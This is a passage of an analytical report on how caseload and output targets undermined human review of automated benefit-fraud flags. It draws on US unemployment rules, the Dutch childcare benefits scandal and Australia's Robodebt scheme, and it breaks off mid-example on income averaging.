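# How caseload targets and time pressure weaken human review of automated flags in public agencies

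## What reviewing a flag involves, and what sets the time for it

Public agencies that pay unemployment, disability, housing or childcare benefits use software to look for claims that may be fraudulent or mistaken. Some of this software compares a claim with other records, such as tax or wage data, and some calculates a risk score. A flag is a claim that the software has marked as risky, inconsistent or probably wrong. Agencies often say that a staff member reviews each flag before anyone loses money. How much this review protects claimants depends partly on how long the reviewer has for each flag.

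A review can be substantive or nominal. In a substantive review, a person examines the evidence, can obtain more, and has the authority to reject the flag. In a nominal review, a person approves the flag without examining enough evidence to be able to reject it. Both can leave the same record, showing a name, a date and a closed case.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and Green points out that even token human involvement takes a decision outside that wording. Seven others call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green finds three elements in those seven: the reviewer can disagree with the software, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the software's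 output. Workload affects the last of these most directly.

### One claim, from match to decision

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker loses her job at the end of March and claims unemployment benefit for the first ten weeks of the next quarter. In the eleventh week she starts a new job at $1,300 a week and stops claiming. Her new employer reports wages of $3,900 for the quarter. The agency's software matches her claim against that wage record and spreads the $3,900 over all thirteen weeks, which gives her earnings of $300 in each of the ten weeks for which she declared none. The software then flags her claim and attaches a proposed overpayment.

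The wage record is accurate and she owes nothing. A reviewer who checks the flag against the wage record will find that they match, because the flag came from that record. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to learn which weeks she worked, but the record holds only a quarterly total.

A risk score would make the reviewer's job harder. Suppose the software had scored her claim 87 out of 100, based on her age, address and past claims, and the agency flagged everything above 80. The reviewer would have no specific contradiction to resolve and would first have to work out what to look for.

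Substantive review of her claim requires five things:

1. The reviewer reads the file, including the weeks she claimed and what she declared for each.
2. The reviewer contacts her, explains what the match turned up, and gives her time to answer.
3. The reviewer seeks evidence from outside the software, in this case the employer's week-by-week payroll.
4. The reviewer records the reasons for the decision, so that she and any appeal body can follow them.
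5. The reviewer has the authority to reject the flag, and rejecting it ends the matter.

Federal rules for American unemployment benefits come close to making this list compulsory. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), the main statement of these rules, sets conditions that states must meet to receive federal money for running their programmes. State staff must investigate a match, contact the claimant, verify the information independently, and give written reasons along with notice of the right to appeal. Only staff may find fraud, because that finding depends on credibility and intent.

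A follow-up set of questions and answers, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1*, rules out several shortcuts. Neither a match alone nor a check against a second database is enough to establish an overpayment. Staff must try to reach both the claimant and the employer, even if the employer supplied the wage record. A state that has only a quarterly total may not spread it over the weeks, which was the error in the invented claim. Under one fairly wide exception, the state may issue a non-fraud overpayment with no further action by staff if the claimant never answers and the employer or another party has supplied enough information to determine the amount for a given week. The two documents do not show whether states followed these rules, and neither sets a minimum review time.

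The deadlines in these documents limit how many days a case stays open, which is different from handling time, the working time a person spends on the case. In one of the U.S. Department of Labor's examples, a match arrives on a Tuesday and the state has until the Friday of the following week either to decide against the claimant or to pay her. During those ten days, a reviewer could spend forty minutes on the claim or not work on it at all.

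In the invented case, the payroll shows that the claimant worked for three weeks, all after she stopped claiming, so the reviewer rejects the flag. A reviewer's decision to reject or change the software's output is called an override. If the reviewer had approved the flag, the claimant would have received a demand for money and could have appealed. The reversal rate is the share of re-examined decisions that are overturned. It needs careful interpretation because people who appeal are rarely a random sample of the people an agency has decided against.

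### The arithmetic of time per flag

A caseload is the number of cases assigned to one worker or team over a period. A processing target is the number of cases a worker or team is expected to finish in a set time, whether or not anyone calls it a quota. A backlog consists of cases that have arrived but that nobody has dealt with.

The average time available for a flag follows from four quantities:

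average time per flag = (staff × productive hours per person × share of that time spent on flags) ÷ number of flags

Productive hours are the working hours left in a year after leave, sickness and training. The agencies in the table are invented. Their reviewers each have 1,400 productive hours and spend all of them on flags, and a proper review is assumed to take 30 minutes.

| Reviewers | Flags per year | Time available per flag | Flags they can review properly | Flags left over |
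|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,000 | 2 hours | all 14,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 140,000 | 6 minutes | 28,000 | 112,000 |
| 20 | 140,000 | 12 minutes | 56,000 | 84,000 |
| 50 | 140,000 | 30 minutes | all 140,000 | 0 |

The agency in the second row adds 112,000 flags to its backlog every year, which is four years' work for its ten reviewers. If they spent half their hours answering phones, the six minutes available for each flag would fall to three.

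The U.S. Department of Labor uses similar inputs to estimate how much state unemployment agencies need for administration: minutes per unit of work, annual hours worked and projected workloads, along with salary rates and overheads.

The formula yields only an average. The ten reviewers might give the most serious tenth of their flags the full 30 minutes each, which would leave a little over three minutes for each of the other 126,000. Or they might spend 30 minutes on each of a fifth of the flags and never open the rest. Both arrangements average six minutes per flag, so telling them apart requires computer logs or testimony from the people who did the work, not just staffing figures. A figure derived from staff numbers is therefore an inference about how much time reviewers could have had, not a measurement of how long they took.

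The quantities in the formula also tend to change together. Calo and Citron (2020) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that under-resourced American agencies turned to automation notably to contain costs. An agency with that motive is likely to be short of staff when its new software begins producing flags. The agency also partly controls the number of flags. Lowering the threshold for a risk score from 80 to 70 produces more flags even with no new claimants.

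Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, goes further and argues that human review can never keep pace with software working at machine scale. He writes that if an agency had enough people to review the software's decisions faithfully, those people could have made the decisions themselves. This argument is persuasive where software decides every case, but weaker where it only flags cases for review. An agency that screens a million claims and flags 14,000 needs people to review only the 14,000, and the first row of the table shows that twenty reviewers could give them ample time. Reviewers have less time for each flag when the number of flags grows and the number of reviewers does not.

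### Four responses to overload

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the standard account of what people do when their work does not fit the hours. It covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over what happens to each person. Their jobs call for individual attention, but their caseloads make it impossible, so they develop routines for getting through the work. Over thousands of cases, those routines become the policy that the public experiences, whatever lawmakers intended.

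Lipsky built this theory mostly from American studies and observations of the 1960s and 1970s, long before benefit agencies reviewed automated flags on a screen. He limited it to workplaces with certain conditions, including a chronic shortage of resources, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who cannot go elsewhere. Flag review in a benefits agency fits those conditions well, but the reviewer may never meet the claimant.

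Four of the responses he described carry over to a queue of flags, and benefit agencies in several countries later showed versions of them.

Reviewers can spend less time on each case. Lipsky cites an observer of one criminal court who found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. He also describes housing inspectors who inspected more premises but lowered their standards and spent less time at each one.

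Reviewers can also skip a step altogether, such as the call to the employer, which would have cleared the claimant in the invented claim. Lipsky uses "rubber-stamping" to mean accepting someone else's judgment to avoid making an independent one. He adds that the habit hides mistakes, because officials who expect cases to fall into familiar types ask only the questions that fit those types, and the answers confirm what they expected.

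A third possibility is to leave flags unread. In Lipsky's account, caseloads often split informally into active and inactive cases. A legal aid lawyer responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be working on about a dozen of their cases, while the rest wait for reasons that have more to do with the demands of the lawyer's day than with the clients' problems. The harm from an unread flag depends on what the agency does in the meantime. If payments continue, a real error keeps costing public money. If the agency suspends payment until someone reviews the flag, the delay leaves the claimant without that money.

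Finally, the agency can make the claimant supply the proof. Lipsky treats forms, documents and waiting as burdens that agencies place on clients to ration a service. He gives the example of New York City, which cut acceptance rates for new welfare cases by 17 percent at seven centres by requiring more documents from applicants and scrutinising them more closely. American unemployment rules limit this practice. The U.S. Department of Labor holds that the agency must take the initiative in gathering evidence. A state may stop current payments when a claimant fails to answer a proper request, but silence alone does not prove that earlier weeks were overpaid.

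Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might expect because of the split between active and inactive cases. Lipsky argues that new staff take over part of everyone's formal caseload, but each of them can still work on only as many cases as a colleague can. More people therefore get attention, but each gets about as much as before. In the second and third rows of the table, doubling the reviewers from ten to twenty raises the time available to only twelve minutes per flag, which is still too little if each flag needs 30. If the reviewers spend 30 minutes on each flag they review anyway, twice as many claimants get a proper review, but 84,000 still get none.

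Later research supports the link between workload and coping, but shows that coping can favour clients. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015), in *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, reviewed studies published from 1981 to 2014 and found workload among the main factors in how frontline workers cope. They also found that workers under stress often "move towards clients", for instance by bending a rule in someone's favour. A newer review of 165 studies, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), links most coping behaviour to organisational and environmental factors, and finds no link between most of it and personal factors. This is a reason to look at caseloads and targets before blaming individual reviewers. Edri-Peer and Cohen (2026), in *Street-level bureaucrats' cognitive coping during public service delivery*, reviewed 129 studies and found that mental forms of coping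 include empathy and compassion as well as cynical reasoning, emotional detachment and sorting people into categories.

Overload does not automatically lead to review in name only, because some reviewers will stay late or make the extra call. It is plausible, though, that this generosity comes less easily to a reviewer who sees a case number and a proposed debt than to a teacher facing a child.

### Why a target can favour acceptance

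A processing target counts each finished case as one, whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the flag, although the two decisions may take very different amounts of work. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override, and cites a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an example.

Suppose a reviewer has a seven-hour day and a target of forty flags. Accepting a flag takes 8 minutes, and rejecting one takes 28 because it requires extra evidence and a supervisor's signature. If ten of the forty flags are wrong, handling all forty correctly takes 520 minutes, which is 100 more than the reviewer has. The reviewer can meet the target by rejecting five of the wrong flags and accepting the other five. Nobody has ordered the reviewer to do this, and the day's figures show forty finished cases.

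Lipsky gives reasons to expect people to respond to such arithmetic. He says that behaviour in organisations drifts towards whatever is measured, and cites the sociologist Peter Blau's study of an employment office. When the office began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, they turned to the people who were easiest to place. A quota also rewards speed, because an inspector who finishes early keeps the remaining time instead of being given another inspection. Managers may not notice the loss of quality, because careful work is hard to measure and clients can seldom compare their treatment with anyone else's.

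The direction of the bias depends on which choice takes more work. If a reviewer can dismiss a flag with one click but has to calculate a debt and write a formal decision to uphold it, the same target would favour dismissal. American unemployment law attaches much of the work to upholding a flag, since staff have to contact two parties and write reasons before they can establish most overpayments. A target there favours upholding flags only if the agency lets reviewers skip those steps. Anyone judging a real target therefore needs to know the steps each outcome required, as well as the target number.

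### Other explanations for nominal review

Lack of time is one of several reasons reviewers might accept wrong flags, and a high acceptance rate does not establish any of them. If 95 percent of flags are correct, reviewers ought to accept 95 percent. Someone has to re-examine a sample of flags thoroughly to find out how many were wrong before asking why reviewers accepted wrong ones. If time pressure is a cause, reviewers should catch more of the wrong flags when they have more minutes for each and the software, rules and information stay the same. An agency could test this by randomly assigning flags to reviewers with lighter and heavier caseloads. If that is not possible, it could compare busy and quiet weeks in the same office, provided the mix of cases stays similar.

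Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Calo and Citron describe a strong psychological tendency to defer to a computer's findings, and experiments have found it even in people with training. Reviewers with this bias would accept wrong flags even when they had time to spare, but would catch the same errors if they saw the file without the software's conclusion. Green argues that even without time pressure, people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A wage match concerns something that has already happened, and a payroll record can settle it, so more time should help more with a data match than with a risk score.

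Reviewers may also lack information. The screen may show a score without the reasons for it, or the agency may never have collected the document that would clear the claimant. Giving reviewers the missing information would then help far more than giving them extra time with the same screen. Appeal files can help show whether missing information led to wrong decisions. If appeal bodies overturn decisions on evidence that was already in the agency's file, missing information was not the cause. If they rely on new documents, it may have been, although the reviewer may simply have had no time to ask for them.

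When review fails because reviewers lack authority, they see the mistake and sign anyway. Notes, emails, testimony, case-system permissions and records of supervisors reversing overrides can show this. Strict law can look much the same to an outside observer. A statute might cancel a whole year's benefit because of one missing form, and a reviewer who read every page would still have to uphold the flag. If the law is the cause, appeal bodies applying the same statute should agree with the reviewer, and outcomes should change when the law or its interpretation changes, even if staffing stays the same.

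These causes can operate together. Lipsky warned that caseload pressure may interact with other working conditions and help cause a behaviour without varying directly with it. An agency might double the time for each flag and see no change because its reviewers still cannot reject a flag without permission. That result would show that more time was not enough by itself, but not whether reviewers who had permission but only six minutes would have done any better.

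## The Dutch benefits office: internal evaluation and case files

The Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, pays allowances towards rent, childcare, health insurance and the cost of raising children. It pays in advance and settles up afterwards, so a family whose claim turns out to be wrong may have to repay many months of allowances. In the childcare benefits scandal, Toeslagen, then part of the national tax office (the Belastingdienst), demanded large repayments from thousands of parents, some of whom had only failed to send a document or to pay a small part of a childcare bill. It began compensating them in 2020. The investigations that followed made internal papers public, including some about the staff who reviewed automated flags and the output their managers expected.

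### The model and the three kinds of team

In 2013 the office discovered organised fraud by people who had registered at Dutch addresses and then claimed benefits. Its responses included a risk classification model, which it ran on applications for rent and childcare benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) explains how the model worked. Staff supplied indicators, such as how many people and how many children were registered at an address, along with past applications that reviewers had found correct or incorrect. The model calculated which combinations of indicators were associated with errors and scored each new application or change accordingly. Staff, not the model, decided who was entitled to benefits.

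The model ranked applications, and the office sent the highest-ranked ones to reviewers as far as capacity allowed, with no fixed cutoff score. In principle this could have protected review time, because the office could send fewer flags in a month with few reviewers. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the office's study of its own files, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications over its lifetime, about 67,000 for rent and 26,000 for childcare. Reviewers lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. New applicants received nothing until the review ended, while people who had reported a change kept their old amount.

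The reviewers worked in teams for *intensief subjectgericht toezicht* (IST), or intensive person-centred supervision. Well-educated staff were meant to examine all of a person's benefits, over several years if necessary. Separate fraud teams handled cases in which a deliberately false claim was almost certain, most of which came from tips and outside bodies.

The Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) was a team from across the tax office that investigated "facilitators", such as childminding agencies suspected of organising benefit abuse. It did not use the model. Once CAF suspected a childcare provider, however, the benefits office could order a manual check of the parents who used it, and IST teams did most of those checks. An IST reviewer could therefore be checking a parent either because the software had flagged them or because CAF suspected their childcare provider.

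### What the instructions required

On paper, an IST review came close to a substantive one. Belastingdienst's *Generiek Behandelkader IST-teams* (2017), the teams' general work instruction, let reviewers choose how to get information, whether by consulting other records, writing to the applicant, or calling the landlord or childcare provider. They had to record the evidence and reasoning behind each decision clearly enough for a colleague to check it. If they found nothing wrong, they could clear the application without further supervision, so they had the authority to reject a flag.

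The instruction was much stricter about doubt. Applicants had to prove their entitlement, and they had no right to the benefit if any part of the claim remained in doubt. If someone did not fully answer a request for documents, the reviewer stopped the benefit or declined to process the application, then sent a letter listing what was still missing. A phone call could settle a doubt but could never replace a missing document. Belastingdienst's *Behandelkader Lopende zaken met hoog risico (IST-team)* (2015), which covered benefits already in payment, usually dated the stop from 1 January of the year under review, so a missing document could turn months of past payments into a debt.

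Lipsky described agencies that shift work onto clients by making them supply proof. Here the instruction itself shifted the work, regardless of the reviewer's workload. Dienst Toeslagen later acknowledged that the order of steps in some of its processes was unlawful. Staff should have sent a reminder and stopped the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed.

### How output targets narrowed the review

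The most direct evidence on time pressure is Belastingdienst's *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017), an internal evaluation. The benefits office's management team commissioned it in September 2017 and received it that December. The evaluator interviewed staff and managers, read internal documents and watched some of the work. She did not try to measure effects, because the office lacked the data.

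IST teams started in 2014 by reviewing whole cases. By November they were missing their production and productivity targets, and managers cut the hours for CAF work so that the teams could finish more of the model's high-risk cases. The evaluator found this ironic because organised abuse through facilitators was one reason for the tougher checks.

Productivity still lagged in 2015. In the first half of that year, IST team leaders received an order to stop reviewing high-risk cases as a whole and check only the benefit the model had flagged. The evaluator could not establish who had decided this or how. The department that distributed the work confirmed the order, and she found it mentioned in the record of one team leader's staff meeting.

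The official Belastingdienst instruction of 25 June 2015 still required whole-case review. According to the change log of the Belastingdienst general instruction, whole-case review was put back in on 29 July 2015, and the February 2017 version still required it. Yet late in 2017 the evaluator found that neither reviewers nor their managers knew of the change, and that most reviewers worked from a text that limited them to the flagged benefit. The manual in force at the time therefore did not show how most of these reviews were done.

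The order also led some of the more highly educated reviewers to leave, because checking a single benefit was less varied and complex. Their departure put more pressure on production. Managers could make up the shortfall by moving work to other teams, but the evaluator noted that staff there were not always equipped for it, and that scores on internal quality checks fell substantially as a result.

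She concluded that heavy production pressure had led reviewers to handle risk signals less intensively, and added that the applicant "does not always get the attention he deserves". Her finding is stronger evidence than a staffing ratio because it links particular shortfalls in output to particular cuts in review. It also came from inside the organisation, and the management team that received it had little to gain from it.

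The evaluation does not show that reviewers upheld more wrong flags, because the evaluator did not re-examine decisions from before and after the order. It is also unclear whether a narrower review was worse for the person under review. Checking every benefit over several years can show that a reliable person has made one mistake, but it also means more requests for documents and more chances of finding a debt. The evaluator found that many high-risk cases were not complex, and she recommended giving those that needed only a single-benefit check to a wider group of staff. The order did, however, take away the chance to judge an odd-looking claim against the rest of a person's circumstances.

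Ms Van de Bospoort, a senior manager, later gave a similar account under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy. She testified that managers had pushed for higher production and that this had narrowed the IST reviews (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). Another reason, she said, was that whole-person reviews took a long time, largely because reviewers asked for several years of documents, and turned up little more than other checks did. On that account, part of the narrowing was a reasonable response to poor results. Her testimony is not fully independent of the evaluation, which she had requested herself, and she joined the management team only in November 2015, after both cuts.

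### A target in euros

The hearing also covered a second, financial target. The IST teams existed because of a 2013 "fraud business case", under which the benefits office received money for extra staff and had to bring in a set return. Van de Bospoort put the required return at €25 million a year. At first, only money the office could reclaim counted toward it. After talks with the ministries responsible for the benefits, payments the office had prevented counted too.

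Unlike a processing target, this one gave no credit for a cleared application, so it favoured upholding flags even if both decisions took the same time. The amount also stayed the same when the model began to find fewer high-risk applications, a drop that managers took as a sign that applications were improving.

Van de Bospoort said that the office always met the target, but that she had worried about losing the IST staff if it did not. In September 2018 the return was still too low. The managers considered asking the ministries to drop the business case, but decided that the conversation would be easier if they had met the target, so they would do everything they could to meet it that year. Van de Bospoort did not say that anyone told a reviewer to reject a valid claim, and she described the IST work as an ordinary check against the law. The target gave managers a motive, but no evidence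 in the hearing connects it to an individual decision.

She described constant tension over whether the office would have enough people. She estimated that perhaps 70 to 80 percent of the staff in its Hague office were temporary workers when she arrived in late 2012, and many soon left. She readily agreed that the organisation was driven by production and instructions, and thought the turnover was one reason the instructions were tight. The Hague office later took on more permanent staff, but the Belastingdienst evaluator still found in 2017 that there was always more work than staff could handle, and that managers treated capacity as fixed and decided within that limit how many cases to send and how deeply staff could examine them.

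The inquiry's final report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), appeared in February 2024. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the office had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. More time for review would not have fixed the faults in how the model selected cases, although reviewers with enough time and discretion could have limited the damage. A full account of the follow-up has been slow to reach Parliament. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD* records that on 24 March 2026 a parliamentary committee reminded the government of its promise to report every year on the inquiry's recommendations.

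### Hours per case

Figures in the Belastingdienst evaluation allow a rough estimate of the time available per flag. The IST teams had 80 full-time posts in 2017, and the evaluator counted about 22,500 signals for 2016. Assuming 1,400 productive hours per post a year, the teams had 112,000 hours, or about 5 hours per signal. Those signals produced nearly 63,000 work items that staff had to close, leaving a little under 1 hour 50 minutes per item.

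Both results are averages of what was available, and there are several reasons not to lean on them:

- The posts and the signals belong to different years, and the office had added two IST teams during 2015 and 2016.
- IST staff also spent time on quality checks and on coaching colleagues, while other teams took about a quarter of the CAF cases and some of the high-risk ones.
- A work item was not a flag. About two-thirds of the items came from processing signals administratively in other parts of the system.
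- The count of signals may include much besides the model's flags. Van de Bospoort guessed that the teams handled perhaps 1,000 of those a month, which would leave more than 9 hours for each if the teams did nothing else.

The office's own internal memo of September 2018, *Risicoselectie Toeslagen* (Toeslagen, 2018), put handling time at more than 3.5 hours for a high-risk rent case and more than 7 hours for a childcare case. Weighted by the model's lifetime mix of rent and childcare flags, those figures average about 4.5 hours, close to the 5 hours from the staffing calculation. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the memo does not explain how the office reached its figures. If the office also divided staff hours by cases, the two results come from nearly the same calculation.

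Still, nothing here suggests that reviewers took only seconds. They may have closed some cases almost at once, but an average of several hours is hard to reconcile with routinely approving flags at a glance.

The memo also shows that handling time accounts for little of a claimant's wait. In a typical case where the reviewer asked for documents, the application came in on 12 April and the first payment went out on 20 July. On the office's monthly timetable, even an application that nobody checked would not have been paid before 20 May. Most of the three months went on waiting for the monthly run of the model, the post, a free reviewer and the next payment date.

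### Where the hours went

Handling times had risen since 2015, even though the order to check only one benefit should have made each case shorter. The rise fits better with the memo's description of an office where the hours went into paperwork than with a simple account in which targets made reviewers hurry.

Reviewers had to consult many systems to get a picture of the applicant and then spend a long time entering the result. Neither task had changed over the years, so the evaluators did not think these tasks explained the rise. They blamed how reviewers assessed cases and how managers directed reviewers. Managers concentrated on production figures and legal compliance, and reviewers spent much of their time reading documents because they had got into the habit of asking applicants for as many as possible. This explanation is incomplete, because the evaluators also reported that the share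 of applicants who got a letter asking for evidence had been falling, though it was still more than half for both benefits in 2018.

Reviewers habitually asked for a standard set of documents because, according to Toeslagen, this took less time than working out what a particular applicant needed to show. A reviewer could save some minutes at the start of a case but then lose much more time reading what came back. If something was missing, the reviewer rejected the whole claim.

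Internal quality checks also favoured strict decisions. The memo gives the example of a reviewer who checks two years of someone's benefit, finds one year correct, and cuts the other because documents are missing. The quality checkers approved such decisions, and they did not mark reviewers down for asking for too much. A reviewer who concluded from the correct year that the person was probably reliable, and left the other year alone, risked a bad mark.

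The IST reviewers had formal authority to clear a flag, but doing so with incomplete paperwork could count against them. A reviewer with an extra hour would therefore still have had good reason to reject the claim. According to the memo, this was the wrong treatment for most of the people concerned, because most errors the teams found looked like honest mistakes and the office was handling them with a process designed for fraudsters.

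Missing information also contributed. In one pilot, the office compared landlords' records with rent applications before selecting any for review. This removed 10 percent of the rent cases that would otherwise have ended without a correction. In other trials, reviewers sent far fewer letters, with no effect on whether the benefits were lawful. The evaluators guessed that handling times were shorter too, but could not measure this.

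By 2018 the office lacked the capacity to review as many cases as before, so it used the risk ranking to send only those with the very highest risk. But it had not fixed the reasons each case took so long.

The Belastingdienst evaluator reported a "hit rate" of 70 to 90 percent for the model's high-risk batches and took it as a sign that the selection worked. But reviewers corrected claims when a document was missing, so a correction did not prove that the claim was wrong. The office also fed the outcomes back into the model as examples of right and wrong applications, so a claim that failed only on paperwork could help the model flag similar claims later.

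### The study of 2,400 files

In 2024 the benefits office examined whether the model's flags had led to harsher treatment than other checks. Staff who had never handled the model's cases read 2,400 files, half of them selected by the model, and recorded what each reviewer had done. Two outside professors supervised the work.

For childcare benefit, Dienst Toeslagen compared the cases selected by the model with applications the office had selected for their large amounts. For rent benefit, it used applications from people whom a reviewer had earlier marked for manual checks. The rent group turned out to be unsuitable for comparison, so the table leaves it out. Those checks often came soon after a previous one, so reviewers had little to ask and sent letters requesting evidence in only 12 of 600 cases.

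| What the files contained | Childcare, selected by the model | Childcare, selected for large amounts | Rent, selected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Report of the review | 561 | 558 | 582 |
| Telephone contact with the applicant or a third party | 96 | 77 | 44 |
| Letter asking for evidence | 448 | 499 | 423 |
| No full reply to that letter | 221 | 197 | 186 |
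| Reminder after no full reply | 71 | 14 | 44 |
| Objection or request for revision | 67 | 81 | 35 |
| Objection or request upheld | 46 | 51 | 19 |

Of the 1,200 files in the model's half, 1,143 contained a report of the review. Somebody had therefore opened nearly all of these cases, which is evidence against flags going through unread. The reports do not show how well the reviewers examined the cases, and the researchers did not assess this.

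Reviewers had phone contact with the applicant or a third party in only 140 of the 1,200 cases, even though the work instruction described a phone call to the childcare provider as the quickest and most reliable way to check hours of care. Of the 407 people who had not fully replied to a letter, 115 got a reminder.

The most informative files in the sample are the 200 flagged by the model that ended with the benefit stopped, 100 for each benefit. Reviewers had written to 185 of these applicants, and 170 had not fully replied. Only 15 of those 170 received a reminder. Most of these people seem to have lost their benefit because the exchange of letters was incomplete, rather than because a reviewer had found evidence against them. A shortage of time would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers conscientiously following the work instruction.

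Applicants in the model's half lodged 102 objections or requests for revision, and the office upheld 65 of them, or 64 percent. In the two comparison groups together, it upheld 105 of 166, or 63 percent. These reversal rates are high, but few people objected, with only about 3,700 objections across all 93,000 selected applications. An objection could also succeed because the applicant had since sent a missing document, in which case the first reviewer might have decided correctly on the original file. The researchers also drew equal numbers from each type of outcome and added a group of recognised victims of the scandal, so none of the totals gives a rate for everyone the model selected.

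The researchers found no sign that reviewers treated applicants more harshly after the model selected them. Reviewers telephoned more often in the model's cases. But the largest difference suggested harsher treatment, because reviewers marked 447 of the model's 1,200 applicants for special handling, against 276 in the comparison groups. That mark sent every later change or application to a reviewer, which added to the office's future workload. The next review involved a new request for evidence in only 13 of the 447 cases.

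Even severe time pressure might not show up in this comparison, because both sets of cases went through the same organisation, with the same shortage of capacity and the same emphasis on output. If every reviewer had half the time needed for a proper check, the two sets of files would look alike. The supervising professors similarly warned that applicants in all the groups may have been treated needlessly harshly.

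The researchers also chose not to judge whether any decision was right, because the rules and the available information had changed over the years. The reason is fair, but the choice leaves the study without an error rate. The researchers drew equal numbers of files from each year to allow for changes in the guidelines, but the published tables combine the years. Readers therefore cannot use them to compare decisions from 2014 with those made after the 2015 order, which would be a much better test of what the targets did.

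### Strict rules as a rival explanation

Until the end of October 2019, the office applied the law very strictly. A reviewer could treat an entire claim as unjustified if the parent had left a small part of the childcare bill unpaid or if some information was missing. The state secretary's letter (Ministerie van Financiën) attributes the large corrections that followed a high risk score mainly to this strictness, and does not mention workload. On that view, reviewers would have reached the same harsh result even with unlimited time.

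Something similar happened after the review, when the office could label a debtor as having acted with "intent or gross negligence" and so bar them from a payment plan based on what they could afford. Dienst Toeslagen counted 3,085 such labels after the model's 26,054 childcare selections. The label was meant to reflect a person's conduct, but in some periods any debt above a certain amount triggered it. In those periods a rule replaced individual judgement, so a lighter caseload would not have restored it.

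The successful objections suggest that the law was not the whole explanation, because the office upheld them under the same law. But if applicants won by sending documents late, strict rules on paperwork could still explain the original decisions. A change in the rules could have helped separate the two causes, but the office relaxed its reading of the law only after October 2019 and ran the model for the last time in November, so staff handled few of the model's flags under the milder rules.

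## Robodebt: staff testimony, disputed targets and the public inquiry

A reviewer had opened nearly every flagged file in the Dutch sample, but under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, many people received debts that no official had examined. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, compared the earnings people declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. It left recipients to explain any difference, and raised a debt if they did not. DHS designed the scheme to need very few staff, but had to bring in many temporary workers because the online system worked so badly. Some DHS compliance staff later said managers held them to a daily target.

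*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) is the fullest account. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the public inquiry, which heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government.

### How officers checked a mismatch before 2015

DHS had matched its records against tax data for some years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission, DHS selected about 20,000 files a year for review, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer looked through each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a ready explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. DHS could raise a debt only after these steps, which came close to substantive review.

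The government adopted Robodebt in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. DHS planned to apply the scheme to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, 2010–11 to 2012–13. At 20,000 files a year, its officers would have needed 43 years to review them all. These cases were also less likely to yield money, because officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so strongest files from each of those years, and the Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money.

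DHS made the larger number possible by changing who did each check, or by dropping the check.

| Step | Before 2015 | Online system from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | A compliance officer looked for information that might explain the mismatch | Software compared the two sets of earnings, usually without an officer |
| Contacting the recipient | The officer asked the recipient about the mismatch | A letter told the recipient to go online and explain it |
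| Asking the employer | The officer used legal powers to get detailed pay information | The recipient had to find old payslips or ask the employer for them |
| Working out fortnightly earnings | The officer used the pay information, and averaged only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Software averaged the employer's total unless the recipient supplied other figures that DHS accepted |
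| Raising a debt | A debt might follow once the officer had finished | Software raised the debt, and could add a 10 percent penalty |

The tax record had once been a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt DHS could treat it as proof of what someone had earned, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

Recipients were poorly equipped to take over the officer's work. They lacked the officer's power to compel a former employer to answer, and some employers had gone out of business. DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Like the agencies Lipsky described, DHS shifted work onto recipients to reduce its own staff costs. It left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told compliance officers to direct people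 back to the website.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax record gave only a total for a period of employment, and employers could report that period as the whole financial year. DHS's software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging. The software in the invented example of the warehouse worker spread her quarterly wages in much the same way.

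Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights, and correctly declares no earnings. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

1. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year without saying when she worked.
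2. The software divides this by 26 and gives her earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight.
3. Earnings of A$1,000 are A$900 above the limit, so the software calculates that her benefit should have fallen by A$450, to A$50.
4. She received A$500, so the software finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.
5. A 10 percent penalty raises the demand to A$6,435.

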